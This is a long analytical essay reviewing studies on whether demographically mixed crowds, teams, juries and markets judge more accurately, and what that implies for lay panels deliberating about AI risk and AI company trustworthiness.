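Most people expect mixing demographic groups to help more than it does. In *Overestimating the wisdom of socially diverse crowds*, a poster on a related study, de Oliveira and Nisbett asked new participants to guess how different groups had answered some of the earlier questions. Online, 201 participants guessed answers about votes in the Ohio presidential primary, and 201 guessed answers about a game between Ohio State and Michigan. Another 64 people, at a festival, guessed how men and women had estimated the share of festival-goers planning to see a female folk act. Participants overestimated how well identity predicted the answers.

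They also said which crowd would be more accurate, one of similar people or one of diverse people:

| Topic | Chose the diverse crowd | Expected no difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Politics | 58% | 18% |
| Football | 56% | 17% |
| Festival | 84% | 10% |

The correct answer, judging by the earlier studies, was that there would be no difference.

De Oliveira and Nisbett then tested whether participants would have been right about mixed crowds if the groups had answered as participants imagined. They built crowds from the imagined answers, with 36 answers each for politics and football and 16 for the festival. On the vote for the Republican candidate Ted Cruz, the mixed crowds had an average error of 28.87 and the uniform ones 28.85. The football results were nearly as close. Mixed crowds were clearly more accurate only on the festival question, with an error of 6.37 compared with 8.39 for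 uniform ones.

So even if the stereotypes had been accurate, they wouldn't have justified the participants' confidence about politics and football. The likely reason is a failure of bracketing, meaning that both groups' answers fell on the same side of the truth. When an average of 36 answers is still wrong by 29 percentage points, most of the error is probably common to both groups, and mixing them can't remove it. This should make us wary of organisers who are sure that a mixed panel will judge better because its members must see things differently.

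### From group averages to individuals

A real difference between groups can still be a poor predictor of what any one member is like. Inferring what a person is like from their group's average is called the ecological fallacy. De Oliveira said in the University of Michigan's announcement that "not all women think alike, not all liberals think alike".

Suppose older people's estimates of a risk average 0.2 standard deviations higher than younger people's, and each group's estimates follow a bell curve. If we pick one older and one younger person at random, the older person will give the higher estimate only about 56% of the time. With a difference of 0.8 standard deviations, which psychologists consider large, the figure is about 71%.

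The arithmetic of mixed crowds also shows that if a category barely predicts individuals' estimates, mixing its groups can't make the average estimate much more accurate. In a population that is half old and half young, the total variance of the estimates is 1 + *d*²/4, where the 1 comes from differences within the groups and *d*²/4 from the difference between them. Age accounts for about 1% of the variance when *d* is 0.2, and about 14% when *d* is 0.8. Mixing the groups can reduce a crowd's squared error by at most the same *d*²/4.

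When a panel needs a new idea, averages matter less than whether at least one member has the missing approach. Suppose, as an invented example, that 30% of women and 20% of men would take a useful approach to a problem. A panel of twelve men has a 93% chance of including at least one such person, and a panel of six men and six women has a 97% chance. The mixed panel's advantage is small because the twelve men already differ enough among themselves.

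A demographic category is most useful when only one group has the relevant experience, because leaving out that group means losing the approach altogether. If 10% of women and no men have the useful approach, a panel of twelve men cannot include anyone who has it, while a panel with six women has a 47% chance of doing so. Few experiences are confined to one group in this way, though pregnancy comes close. On most questions, an organiser would first have to show that the relevant experience is so concentrated.

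### How much does a shared background cost?

Comparing twins is a much stronger test of how similarity affects judgment than comparing people by gender or ethnicity. In *Genetically-diverse crowds are wiser*, Barneron, Yaniv and colleagues (2024) showed twins in Israel photographs of nine jars and asked each twin separately to estimate how many candies each jar contained. The two studies had 602 participants in total, with an average age of about 12 in the first and 16 in the second.

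The researchers averaged each twin's estimate with their co-twin's and measured the error. They then did the same for each twin paired with every unrelated twin in the study. Because both sets of pairs contained the same people, the unrelated pairs couldn't do better by having more able members, only by having errors that were less alike.

The table shows how much more accurate the unrelated pairs were than the co-twins, in standard deviations of the pairs' errors. A negative figure means the co-twins were more accurate.

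| Type of twins | First study | Second study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identical | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Fraternal, same sex | 0.06 | −0.09 |
| Fraternal, different sex | −0.02 | −0.02 |

Only the differences for identical twins were statistically significant. Same-sex fraternal twins usually share their parents, home, age, ethnicity and class, along with about half the genes that vary between people. Yet averaging their guesses worked about as well as averaging those of two unrelated children.

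Identical twins also share nearly all their genes, and they lost only about a tenth of a standard deviation. Barneron and colleagues attribute this loss to genetic similarity, on the usual assumption in twin research that a shared environment makes identical and same-sex fraternal twins about equally alike. The two types differed clearly only in the second study (*p* = 0.009, against 0.141 in the first).

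Looking for the mechanism, Barneron and colleagues also found that identical twins' guesses were closer together and more strongly correlated than those of the same people in unrelated pairs, and fell on opposite sides of the true number less often. This fits the reasoning in the review chapter *The Social Psychology of the Wisdom of Crowds* that independent errors are more likely to fall on opposite sides of the truth.

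Two strangers of the same ethnicity or class have far less in common than fraternal twins do. If growing up in the same family doesn't measurably reduce the value of a second opinion, sharing a demographic category probably doesn't either, at least for estimating the number of candies in a jar. The comparison is weaker for questions on which parents may pass down their opinions, such as whether to believe what a large company says.

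### Differences closer to the judgment

Mixing people improves estimates when they differ in how they make the judgment. *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity* reports three experiments in which some people judged intuitively and others analytically. Crowds combining both kinds of judgment were more accurate than crowds with only one kind or crowds whose members had no particular instructions. In the first two experiments, an intuitive judge's errors were less correlated with an analytical judge's than with another intuitive judge's.

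In the third experiment, the analytical judges were individually more accurate than the intuitive ones, but crowds that mixed the two were still more accurate than purely analytical crowds. The less accurate members improved the average because they made different mistakes. The experimenters produced this variety by changing how people went about the task, instead of inferring it from a proxy. This doesn't show that an organiser could find people who naturally differ in this way and would still differ after weeks of shared briefings.

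Political outlook is an intermediate kind of trait, closer than age or ethnicity to how someone reads a political question. According to Barneron and colleagues, *The wisdom of polarized crowds* (Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2019) found that ideologically mixed groups of Wikipedia editors produced better collections of articles than uniform ones. But when de Oliveira and Nisbett averaged the predictions of liberals and conservatives, mixing the two made almost no difference. People whose predictions are averaged never meet, whereas Wikipedia editors can read and challenge one another's work, so some of the benefit on Wikipedia may come from their arguments.

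## When do demographically mixed groups perform better?

De Oliveira and Nisbett averaged people's estimates, which leaves out the effects of group members talking, arguing and dividing up the work. Studies of real teams include these effects. Researchers measure how mixed each team is and how well it performs, then calculate the correlation between the two. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and is near 0 when more mixed teams do neither better nor worse overall.

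Wallrich, Opara and colleagues (2024) pooled 2,638 of these correlations from 615 reports in a meta-analysis, *The relationship between team diversity and team performance*. None of the earlier meta-analyses they list covered more than 146 studies. They searched in 13 languages, and a journal accepted their hypotheses and methods before they collected the data, which makes it harder to fit the hypotheses to the results.

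| Kind of diversity | What the studies mostly measured | Correlations | Average | Share of variance in performance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demographic | Gender (38%), age (35%) | 1,105 | .014 | 0.02% |
| Cognitive | Level of education (32%), degree subject (28%) | 747 | .020 | 0.04% |
| Job-related | Length of service (42%), role (41%) | 786 | .042 | 0.18% |

Wallrich and colleagues decided in advance that a correlation below .1, which corresponds to 1% of the variance, would be too small to matter. All three averages are well below that. They are significantly above zero, but with this much data even a negligible effect can be statistically significant.

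### What a correlation of .014 means

Suppose a set of teams has performance scores with a standard deviation of 10 points. With a correlation of .014, a team whose demographic mixture is one standard deviation above average should score about 0.14 points above average. If both measures follow bell curves, the more mixed of two randomly chosen teams would perform better about 50.4% of the time.

Each of these correlations is for one trait, but a panel mixes several. If the traits' effects simply add up, five unrelated traits, each with a correlation of .014, would together account for only about 0.1% of the variance. Particular combinations of traits might matter more, but Wallrich and colleagues leave that to future research.

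The correlations vary a lot around the average. For demographic diversity, Wallrich and colleagues expect about 80% of them to be between −.178 and .205, leaving aside chance variation in the samples. At the top of the range, the more mixed of two teams would do better about 57% of the time, and at the bottom about 44%. If the correlations follow a bell curve, roughly a quarter of them are above .1 and nearly as many are below −.1.

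Mixed teams do noticeably better in some settings and noticeably worse in others, so it would be wrong to conclude that diversity makes no difference. An organiser who could tell which setting a panel resembles would have reason to expect a benefit or a loss.

The average of .014 might be slightly too high or too low. Wallrich and colleagues estimate that only about a third of the significant negative correlations they would expect for demographic diversity have been published, so the true average may be lower. But the average rose to .025 when they used only objective measures of performance, such as a sports team's results, so people who rate mixed teams may be judging them a little too harshly. Neither correction brings the average close to .1.

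### What the studies call cognitive diversity

The low figure of .020 isn't a direct test of Page's theory, because Wallrich and colleagues use "cognitive diversity" for differences in education, values, personality and intelligence. Level of education and degree subject make up 60% of the data.

Page's concept is about how people represent a problem and search for solutions. Two economists with the same degree would not make a team more diverse in degree subject, even if one thinks of AI companies as players in a game and the other looks for historical precedents. A school leaver and a professor would count as diverse in education even if they approached the problem in the same way. Level of education is also a proxy for how people think, and maybe not a much better one than age.

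Narrower categories are more informative. Correlations were small but significantly positive for differences in degree subject, role and nationality. Wallrich and colleagues think these differences reflect different bodies of knowledge. For age, ethnicity, level of education and values, the average correlations did not differ significantly from zero. This gives some support to Larks, who expected mixing professions to bring more variety than mixing races, ages and sexes, but the advantage is tiny.

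Gender doesn't fit this pattern, because its correlation was also significantly positive. Wallrich and colleagues speculate that firms that recruit women from under-represented groups make better use of the available talent. If they are right, mixed teams do better because their individual members are more talented, even if the women think no differently from the men.

### Does the task make a difference?

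Page's theory implies that diversity should help more when a task is difficult and has many possible solutions. Wallrich and colleagues looked for moderators, which are characteristics of the task or the team that change the strength of the correlation.

Across all kinds of diversity, the average correlation was .058 for research and development teams and .020 for other teams. It was .056 when the outcome was creativity or innovation and .020 when it was something else. Correlations for cognitive and job-related diversity were also stronger when tasks were more complex.

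By contrast, the correlation between demographic diversity and performance was no stronger for complex tasks or creative work. This weakens the argument from inclusion, because an advocate could otherwise reasonably have attributed the average correlation of .014 to most teams doing routine work.

However, Wallrich and colleagues classified a task as highly complex if it required postgraduate education or extensive professional expertise, so professional sport counted as complex. Modellers use the word differently. In *Network Structure shapes the Impact of Diversity in Collective Learning* (2023), a complex task is one with a "rugged" landscape of solutions, where a group can get stuck on a peak that isn't the highest. Hong and Page's random ring is rugged in this sense. A task can require years of training and still have one well-known best method, while a group planning a village festival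 needs no degree but can easily get stuck on a plan that isn't the best. The finding about complexity therefore doesn't show whether demographic diversity helps on rugged problems.

The link between diversity and performance did not differ consistently between long-standing and new teams, or significantly with how closely members had to work together. Wallrich and colleagues also wanted to test whether diversity helps more when members feel safe to speak up, which a good facilitator tries to ensure, but couldn't because few studies reported how safe members felt and those that did always reported high levels.

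### How much do workplace teams resemble a lay panel?

In the meta-analysis, 48% of the studies are of management teams, mostly the top managers of a company. Top managers have had long careers and have often worked together for years, while the members of a lay panel are usually strangers who work together for only a few days or weeks. Researchers may also judge management teams by their firm's profits, which depend on much besides the quality of the team's discussions.

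The data also cover some relevant social categories poorly. Only about 100 of the 1,105 demographic correlations (9%) concern race or ethnicity, and Wallrich and colleagues did not set out to code class. An advocate who thinks cleaners and warehouse workers would see risks that graduates miss can fairly reply that nobody in this literature has tested the claim.

*Information elaboration and epistemic effects of diversity* considers whether findings from business teams apply to scientists. It warns against assuming that they carry over unchanged but argues that it would be wasteful to ignore them. The same seems right for panels. The meta-analysis is good evidence against a general rule that demographic mixing improves group performance. It is weaker evidence about a facilitated group of strangers discussing an open question, but organisers who expect such a group to be an exception should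 say why.

### What happens inside mixed teams?

A common explanation for the small average effects is that diversity both helps and hurts teams. According to the categorization-elaboration model, members of a mixed team sort one another into "us" and "them" (social categorization), which causes friction, but they also exchange and work through a wider range of information (information elaboration), which improves their decisions. Wallrich and colleagues think these effects roughly cancel out on average.

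If so, organisers could keep the benefit by having a facilitator reduce the friction, provided the benefit exists. Traylor, Dinh and colleagues (2024), in *It's about the process, not the product*, looked for both effects in a meta-analysis of 406 results from 38,304 teams. They found that demographic diversity was associated with more social categorisation, but found no support for a link with information elaboration.

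Reineke, Steinmetz and Isidor, in *Diversity, Team Mechanisms, and Performance*, used 218 studies to test directly whether two opposing effects were cancelling out. They had predicted a positive link between ethnic diversity and information elaboration but found a weak negative one. Differences in gender and age had no significant effect on either process.

The two meta-analyses disagree about friction in demographically mixed groups, but neither found that these groups perform better. The fourth link in the chain from inclusion to better judgment is that members voice their differences and the group uses them. In ordinary workplaces, demographic mixing alone doesn't seem to make this happen.

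I wouldn't treat this as conclusive, because Reineke and colleagues found no significant effect of differences in members' roles, education or experience either. A team of engineers and salespeople presumably has more information to exchange than a team of engineers, so the studies may measure information elaboration too crudely to detect the difference. *Reviewing and Revisiting the Processes and Emergent States Underlying Team Diversity Effects* also says that researchers have neglected how the social and informational processes affect each other.

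### Assigning people to groups at random

A correlation between diversity and performance in existing teams doesn't show that diversity improves performance. Success may lead to diversity instead, for example by making it easier for a company to recruit widely. Assigning people to groups at random rules this out.

In *Diversity in Teams*, Darova and Duchene (2024) studied undergraduates in an introductory economics course at a large private university. A computer put the students into homework groups of three or four, which worked together for a semester. In one cohort, 167 groups did creative tasks, alternating between inventing an exam question and writing about a current event, such as Starbucks closing some of its New York stores. In another cohort, 163 groups did a standard task, explaining the solution to an existing exam question.

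Darova and Duchene measured diversity by comparing every pair of students in a group and averaging the share of characteristics on which the two differed. If the characteristics are gender and ethnicity, a group of four white men scores 0. A group of two white men and two Hispanic women scores 0.67, because four of the six pairs differ in both. A group with a white man, a Hispanic man, an East Asian woman and a South Asian woman scores 0.83.

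On the standard task, groups that were more mixed got lower marks. The estimated effect was 2.3 standard errors below zero (a standard error is roughly how far chance moves an estimate), so it is unlikely to be due to chance. On the creative tasks, they got higher marks, but the estimate was only 1.5 standard errors above zero. It became statistically significant only when Darova and Duchene allowed for a curved relationship.

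That curve is lowest at about one standard deviation below average diversity, which implies that completely uniform groups also did better than groups of average diversity. Very few groups were that uniform, so this is weak evidence, but it doesn't fit well with the paper's summary that diversity enhances performance on creative tasks.

Darova and Duchene didn't randomise the type of task, so another difference between the two cohorts might explain why the results differ. The teaching assistants who marked the work also knew the groups, since each group presented its answers in class. I take the loss on standard tasks fairly seriously but treat the gain on creative ones as tentative.

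Darova and Duchene found a clearer pattern in students' ratings of their teamwork. In both cohorts, very uniform and very mixed groups reported better teamwork than groups in between. They suggest that moderately mixed groups can split along a "faultline", as when a group consists of two white men and two Hispanic women. A panel organiser who divides members among small tables could create such splits even if the panel as a whole is representative.

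Other studies that Darova and Duchene describe also give mixed results. In a field experiment by Hoogendoorn and colleagues, ethnic diversity improved the performance of teams of business students who set up companies. Lyons found that differences in birthplace made teams perform worse on highly specialised tasks. Dutcher and Rodet found no measurable effect of demographic diversity on creativity after controlling for differences in members' experience. We would expect this last result if differences in experience are what improve creativity and demographic categories only sometimes indicate those differences.

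### Posing problems and solving them

Sulik, Bahrami and Deroy (2021), in *The Diversity Gap*, respond to disappointing results like these by arguing that researchers have looked for the benefits of cognitive diversity in the wrong kinds of task. They expect it to help most with complex, creative problems that have several stages, especially in the early stages, when people decide what the problem is and think of hypotheses.

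NOMIS Foundation's *Diversity discovers better problems, not just better solutions* (2021) explains the reasoning. In a pub quiz, a logic puzzle or a yes-no political forecast, only knowing the right answer matters. A diverse group is more likely to include someone who knows it, but discussion can be slow, make people overconfident or distract them with irrelevant ideas. With an open question, such as how Brexit will affect the economy, the group must first decide which effects matter and how to think about them. People who are alike may settle too early on one view of the problem, as the residents of New Haven would have done if they had considered only where to park the police car.

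This explanation for why the averages are so small is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Wallrich and colleagues compared tasks that call for many ideas with tasks that call for one best idea and found no significant difference, but they had usable data from only 90 samples and could easily have missed one. *The Effect of Problem Construction on Team Process and Creativity* reports that people produce more creative solutions when told to define the problem first, but describes research on how teams do this as sparse.

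*The effect of diversity on group decision-making* analyses 500 online discussions of the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle in which people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. More diverse groups were more successful, which appears to contradict Sulik and colleagues' expectation that diversity brings little benefit on puzzles with one right answer. But none of the paper's three measures of diversity is demographic. Two are the number of different ideas at the start and the content of the discussion. The third is the size of the group, and a larger group is more likely to include someone who can solve the puzzle.

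Even if Sulik and colleagues are right, their argument is about cognitive diversity, so it supports demographic mixing only if demographic mixing brings cognitive diversity. Research on creative groups offers little support for that link. According to *Revisiting the Effects of Gender Diversity in Small Groups on Divergent Thinking*, differences in knowledge and skill generally help groups perform, while the findings on demographic differences are mixed. Inventing an exam question is a case of posing a problem, and the gain that Darova and Duchene found on their creative tasks was uncertain.

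### Which questions about AI risk fit the description?

Forecasting the answer to a question that is already written fits badly with the conditions under which demographically mixed groups perform better. Given a yes-no question that events will settle, such as "Will an AI system cause a national power cut before 2030?", a panel only has to get the probability right. Choosing what to forecast is a much more open task. A panel that asked about power cuts but never thought to ask about hospital records could forecast accurately and still miss the main danger.

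Technical questions divide in the same way. Finding out why a model misbehaved starts with listing possible causes, where a range of approaches should help, and ends with tests that rule most of them out. Listing causes is creative, but it also requires knowing how such systems work, so the useful diversity is probably among specialists with different training. A demographically mixed lay panel is unlikely to provide it.

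Whether a company deserves trust is a better fit, because the panel has to decide for itself which promises matter, what would count as breaking one, and whom to ask besides the company. These decisions frame the problem, and they don't obviously require technical training. Once the panel has settled on a specific question, such as whether the company published a safety report by the date it promised, someone only needs to look up the answer.

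Deciding how much risk is acceptable also fits the description, since people must decide which outcomes count and for whom. But better performance is hard to define here. A mixed panel might raise more considerations than a uniform one, which would add knowledge, but it might also weigh them differently because its members hold different values.

In all four cases, the part of the work best suited to a varied group comes early and is often finished before a panel meets. If a government asks a panel to choose between three options for licensing AI models, officials have already decided what the problem is. Sulik and colleagues' argument would support bringing in a varied group earlier, while the problem is still being defined.

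## Can visible differences help when members think alike?

The arguments so far assume that demographic mixture helps a group by bringing in people who think differently. Peters discusses a rival account, in which mixture helps because people check claims more carefully and voice doubts more readily when they can see that the others are not all like them. The group could then do better even if, say, men and women approach the problem in the same way. If this account is right, it matters much less that demographic categories predict thinking so poorly.

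This account still depends on members having different opinions, but the differences don't have to follow demographic lines. Suppose three of the twelve people on a panel privately doubt a company's claim that it can always shut down its AI model. They might keep quiet on a uniform panel but speak up on a mixed one. If no member had any doubts, mixing the panel would not bring any to light.

### Believing people and going along with them

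Suppose a retired teacher on the panel hears another retired teacher say that the company's safety tests are sound. She may believe him because he seems sensible and similar to her. Or she may still think the tests are weak but say nothing, because she expects the two of them to agree and doesn't want to annoy him.

A group member may give up a doubt because she trusts a colleague too much, which psychologists call informational influence, or keep it to herself because she feels pressure to agree, which they call normative influence. Fazelpour and Steel, in *Diversity, Trust and Conformity*, connect both with groups of similar people. A secret ballot would reveal a doubt she had kept to herself, but not one she had given up.

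Even a trivial similarity can make people expect agreement. Peters describes an experiment in which Phillips and Loyd told students they would work in teams of three to choose which company a firm should buy. Some students were told that both teammates lived on their side of campus, and others were told that only one did. Many students expected people from their own side to share their views on the purchase. When someone from the majority dissented, members of uniform teams disliked the disagreement more and put less effort into the task than members of mixed teams.

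### An outsider in a murder mystery

Katherine Phillips, Katie Liljenquist and Margaret Neale (2009) tested the account on members of student fraternities and sororities. Each participant read a murder mystery and named the most likely suspect. Three members of the same society then discussed the case for five minutes before a newcomer joined them, either from their own society or from another. The researchers also varied how many of the original three (none, one or two) agreed with the newcomer about the suspect.

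Groups were more likely to identify the culprit when the newcomer was an outsider, whether or not any of the other three members agreed with the newcomer, and the advantage was larger when at least one did. According to Kellogg School of Management's *Embracing the 'socially distinct' outsider* (2009), the newcomers didn't necessarily ask tougher questions, know anything new or hold out for a different view. Phillips's explanation is that members who agreed with an outsider risked looking disloyal to the others, so they argued carefully from the evidence. The rest of the group also worked harder to resolve the awkwardness.

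The groups with outsiders were less confident in their answers and thought they had worked together less well. According to *The Pain is Worth the Gain*, another version of the research, members who agreed with an insider felt the group supported their view, but they performed worse than those who disagreed with the insider. Panel organisers should therefore be careful about relying on members' own ratings of a discussion, because members may rate a poor discussion highly if it felt comfortable.

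There is little reason to think that members of different fraternities solve murders differently, so this is a good test of whether mixture can help when members think alike. It tests demographic mixture less directly, because people choose their fraternity and may see another as a rival. The three original members also already had a relationship to protect. Most people on a panel chosen by lottery have never met, so a member has much less to lose by agreeing with someone of another age or ethnicity.

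### Price bubbles

Levine, Apfelbaum and colleagues (2014), in *Ethnic diversity deflates price bubbles*, studied markets in which traders can push the price of a stock far above its true value. They ran experiments in Southeast Asia, with Chinese, Malay and Indian participants, and in North America, with White, Latino and African American participants. (Some later papers say that the participants traded real estate, but they traded stocks.)

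The researchers randomly assigned people to uniform markets, where everyone belonged to the locally dominant ethnic group, or to mixed markets with at least one person from an ethnic minority. Participants could see who else was in their market before trading began. They received all the information needed to work out the stocks' true value, and each answered ten practice questions alone. They then traded for real money by computer, without talking to each other or knowing who had made each offer.

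Prices in the mixed markets matched true values 58% better, though the practice answers had shown no difference in skill between the two groups of traders (*p* = 0.93). Trading in mixed markets made prices more accurate than the practice answers, while trading in uniform markets brought no improvement and often reduced accuracy. Traders in uniform markets were more likely to accept offers, especially inflated ones, and prices there fell further when a bubble burst.

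The traders were anonymous, so they had little reason to buy at a bad price to please someone. Levine and colleagues conclude that people in uniform markets trusted one another's decisions too much. But as Peters points out, the researchers didn't measure trust. Traders in mixed markets may instead have expected fiercer competition, or thought that the others knew something they didn't.

The effect is surprisingly large. The reported statistics imply about 30 markets and a correlation of roughly .6 between mixture and accuracy, whereas the average correlation for real teams is close to zero. Small experiments that find a significant effect tend to overstate it, because only large estimates reach significance in a small sample. The similar results at the two sites are reassuring, but the same researchers ran both, so an independent replication would be stronger evidence.

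The traders may also have differed in how they think. Fazelpour and Steel note that people from different ethnic groups could use different pricing methods that work equally well individually and better in combination, as in Hong and Page's model. The practice questions would not have revealed this. Also, because no market consisted entirely of minority traders, the experiment can't fully separate the effect of mixing ethnic groups from any difference in how minority traders trade.

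### Mixed juries

Sommers (2006), in *On Racial Diversity and Group Decision Making*, recruited 200 people in Michigan, 121 of them while on jury duty. Of the 200, 26 were spares who left before the discussion, and the rest formed 29 mock juries of six. According to The Brown Daily Herald's *Diversity leads to more thorough group decision-making, study finds* (2006), 14 juries were all White and 15 were mixed. Each mixed jury had four White and two Black members, because Sommers thought a single Black juror might give in to the majority or stay silent.

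The juries watched a 30-minute video of the trial of a Black man for sexual assault. Everyone then gave a private verdict before the discussion:

| Jurors | Voted guilty before discussion |
| --- | --- |
| White, in all-White juries | 50.5% |
| White, in mixed juries | 33.8% |
| Black, in mixed juries | 23.3% |

White jurors in mixed juries were significantly less likely than those in all-White juries to vote guilty before the discussion, when they had only seen who else was on the jury. During the discussion, they also cited more facts from the case, made fewer errors and were more willing to discuss racism. The Brown Daily Herald reported that the juries' final decisions were nevertheless similar.

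Fewer errors are evidence of better judgment, but fewer guilty votes would be only if we knew that the defendant was innocent. Sommers had predicted the change in votes because sitting with Black jurors might remind White jurors of their wish to avoid prejudice. This differs from trusting similar people less or feeling less pressure to agree with them, and it depends on the subject. It might affect a panel judging whether an AI system discriminates against Black job applicants, but probably not one judging whether a company can keep control of its model.

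Asking jurors about racism also changed the votes. Half the juries answered a few written questions about racism before the video, and 34.4% of their members voted guilty, compared with 47.1% of jurors who answered neutral questions. That is a difference of about 13 percentage points, while mixing the juries shifted the vote by about 20.

### Agents that differ only in their group

In a simulation, unlike an experiment with people, researchers can make sure that members of different groups think in the same way. Fazelpour and Steel simulated small groups of agents, usually ten, that choose repeatedly between two options, like doctors choosing between two treatments. Option A succeeds 50% of the time and option B 50.1%, but the agents don't know this. Each round has three steps:

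1. Every agent picks the option that it currently estimates to be better, and tries it 1,000 times.
2. It sees its own results and those of the agents it has links to.
3. It updates its estimates using all these results.

For example, an agent might start with an estimate for B equivalent to having seen 2 successes in 4 tries. If it then sees 510 successes in 1,000 more tries, its new estimate is 512 out of 1,004, or about 51%.

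On average, B produces only one more success per 1,000 tries than A, while chance typically moves the count by about 16, so B often looks worse. If a run of bad luck leads every agent to switch to A, nobody tries B any more, and the group never discovers its mistake.

Fazelpour and Steel then divided the agents into two groups and had each agent give less weight to the other group's results. With a weight of 0.1, 510 successes in 1,000 count as 51 in 100. This distrust is unjustified, because both groups' results are equally reliable. They ran each simulation 10,000 times and counted a run as a success if every agent ranked B above A after 3,000 rounds.

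When every agent was linked to every other, moderate distrust helped. Even agents that gave the other group's results a weight of 0.0125 did better than agents with complete trust, though agents that gave them a weight of 0.005 did worse than both. Distrust slows the spread of a misleading result, so some agents keep trying B long enough to discover that it is better. The benefit was greatest when the two groups were equal in size.

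When agents were linked only to their neighbours in a ring, distrust made little difference until it became severe, and then it did harm. Results already spread slowly around a ring, so the agents had less need for further delay.

The benefit doesn't depend on demographic groups. Fazelpour and Steel acknowledge that on a hard problem like this one, the agents would also do better if each gave the others' results somewhat less weight. A panel organiser could achieve something similar by having members work at separate small tables before comparing conclusions.

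### When pressure splits a group

In another simulation, Fazelpour and Steel modelled pressure to agree. An agent now cares about its own group's approval as well as about success, and chooses the option with the higher value of:

*(1 − κ) × estimated success rate + κ × share of all agents who belong to its own group and chose the option last time*

The number κ (kappa) measures how much the agent wants to conform. Agents from the other group count in the total but exert no pressure, so they dilute the pressure from the agent's own group.

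Suppose one agent out of ten estimates that A succeeds 50% of the time and B 51%. It chose B last time, and the other nine chose A. With these invented estimates, the formula gives:

| κ | Group | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | Ten alike | 0.508 | 0.502 | A |
| 0.02 | Five from each group | 0.498 | 0.502 | B |
| 0.05 | Five from each group | 0.495 | 0.490 | A |

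The agent abandons B, the option it believes in, when the group is uniform. In the mixed group, it keeps trying B when the pressure is weak, and the others can learn from its results, but it gives way when the pressure is stronger.

The full simulation showed a similar pattern, with mixed groups doing better than uniform ones when conformity was weak and worse when it was strong. They did worse under strong conformity because the two halves of a mixed group often settled on opposite options. The simulation shows what would follow if real people felt less pressure to conform in mixed company, but it isn't evidence that they do, because Fazelpour and Steel built that effect into the formula.

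Fazelpour and Rubin, in *Diversity and homophily in group inquiry*, extended the model to larger groups in which agents tend to form links with their own kind. Without pressure to conform, this tendency made no appreciable difference to how often a group eventually found the better option. With slight pressure (κ = 0.004), it did a lot of damage. These are the success rates for 40 agents, half from each group:

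| Chance of a link with own group, compared with the other | Full trust | Distrust of the other group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 89.9% | 84.0% |
| Twice as high | 79.7% | 61.8% |
| Eight times as high | 60.0% | 45.5% |

Agents linked mostly to their own group face almost as much pressure as they would in a uniform group. If they also discount the few results they get from the other group, they are unlikely to learn that their own group is wrong. A panel with equal numbers of young and old members can have the same problem if the two age groups sit and talk separately.

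### Differences that nobody can see

This account depends on members knowing that their group is mixed. Religion, politics, sexual orientation and class are often hard to see, and people may hide them. A panel could include a warehouse worker and a company director without the other members realising it. Both could still contribute what they know, but the difference between them would not make anyone more careful.

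Peters therefore distinguishes between knowing that a group is mixed and knowing who belongs to which category. Suppose a facilitator tells a panel that its members differ widely in politics and class, but doesn't say who is who. Members have a reason to expect disagreement from whoever is speaking, but they can't easily side with people like themselves because they don't know who those people are. Peters argues that this could provide the benefits of visible diversity without the hostility that may follow when people compete or feel that their group is under threat.

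Knowing each other's demographics can also lead members to listen to the wrong person. Peters cites a study of 97 teams by van Dijk and colleagues, in which people expected women to do better on emotional tasks than on mathematical ones, and expected the reverse of men. When these expectations were wrong, overrated members had too much influence, and exchanging more information made the team perform worse. A panel on AI could make the same mistake by deferring to a young man because he looks like a programmer.

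Peters's proposal is plausible but has little direct support. Peters relies partly on a study by Levine and colleagues, in which traders knew that their market was ethnically mixed but not who had made each offer. However, the traders had seen one another beforehand, and ethnicity is often visible. To test the proposal, researchers would have to tell some groups about a hidden difference and not tell others. Telling a panel that it is politically divided might also encourage members to guess who is on the other side.

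### Would it work on a panel about AI?

Laboratory groups meet briefly, and most of the experiments had at most a few hundred participants. Traylor and colleagues found no clear sign that demographically mixed teams in real workplaces work through information more thoroughly, as this account predicts they would. A panel on AI might still benefit, but only under fairly specific conditions.

Visible differences would help only if the panel's errors came from members copying or deferring to one another. If twelve people all accept a misleading presentation by an AI company, trusting one another less won't protect them, because the mistake came from the company. The organisers would do more good by inviting a critic of the company.

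Members would also need to notice their differences and expect them to matter to the question. They might expect age to matter in a discussion of AI companions for teenagers, but much less in one about whether a safety test was adequate. But the differences must not be so charged that members stop listening to one another. Levine and colleagues suggest that confidence in others' decisions, which harms a market, may help in other settings. Unlike a trader, who can profit by doubting everyone, panel members have to rely on one another's accounts of things they haven't seen for themselves.

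How the panel meets matters as much as who is on it. The simulations support using small groups in which everyone hears everyone else and the pressure to conform is weak. That suggests seating members at mixed tables, preferably with at least two people from any minority, and changing the seating between sessions so that members talk to different people.

Demographic mixture would help less in a well-facilitated panel. If members write down their judgments before anyone speaks, and the facilitator reads out the dissenting ones without names, even members of a uniform panel will hear one another's doubts. To test whether mixture adds anything, organisers could give mixed and uniform panels the same question and use these procedures in half of each. If the account is right, mixture should help mainly in the panels without these procedures, where members have to speak up unaided.

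## Do demographic groups judge AI risk differently?

De Oliveira and Nisbett tested mixed crowds on questions such as football scores and election results, where people's gender or age gives them little stake. AI could divide people more sharply, because some are more likely to lose their jobs to it or be offended by a stereotyped AI image. If social groups judge AI's risks very differently, the finding that mixing crowds did little to improve ordinary estimates may not carry over to a panel on AI.

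### Women, men and uncertain job gains

In November 2023, Beatrice Magistro, Sophie Borwein and colleagues surveyed people in the United States and Canada about generative AI for a study published in *PNAS Nexus* in January 2026. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Women think artificial intelligence is riskier than men do, study finds*, 3,049 people rated from 0 to 10 how strongly they agreed that the technology's risks outweigh its benefits for them and their communities. Women averaged 4.87 and men 4.38.

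Women's average rating of whether AI's risks outweigh its benefits was 11% higher than men's, but both averages were below the midpoint, and women's was close to neutral. Northeastern Global News (2026), in *Faced with uncertainty, women are more skeptical of AI than men*, misread this as women being about 11% more likely than men to think that the risks outweigh the benefits. The averages don't show how many people of either gender were above the midpoint.

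The standardised difference (*d*) is the gap of 0.49 points divided by the standard deviation of individual ratings. It would be about 0.16 if the standard deviation was 3 points, 0.20 if it was 2.5, and 0.25 even if it was only 2. The gap is therefore probably small by psychologists' usual standard.

Magistro and colleagues also offered participants an imaginary choice between a certain $1,000 and a 50% chance of $2,000. Both options are worth the same on average, so people who prefer the certain money dislike risk. More women than men preferred the certain money. Men and women who chose the gamble saw about the same risk in AI, but there was a clear gap between men and women who chose the certain money.

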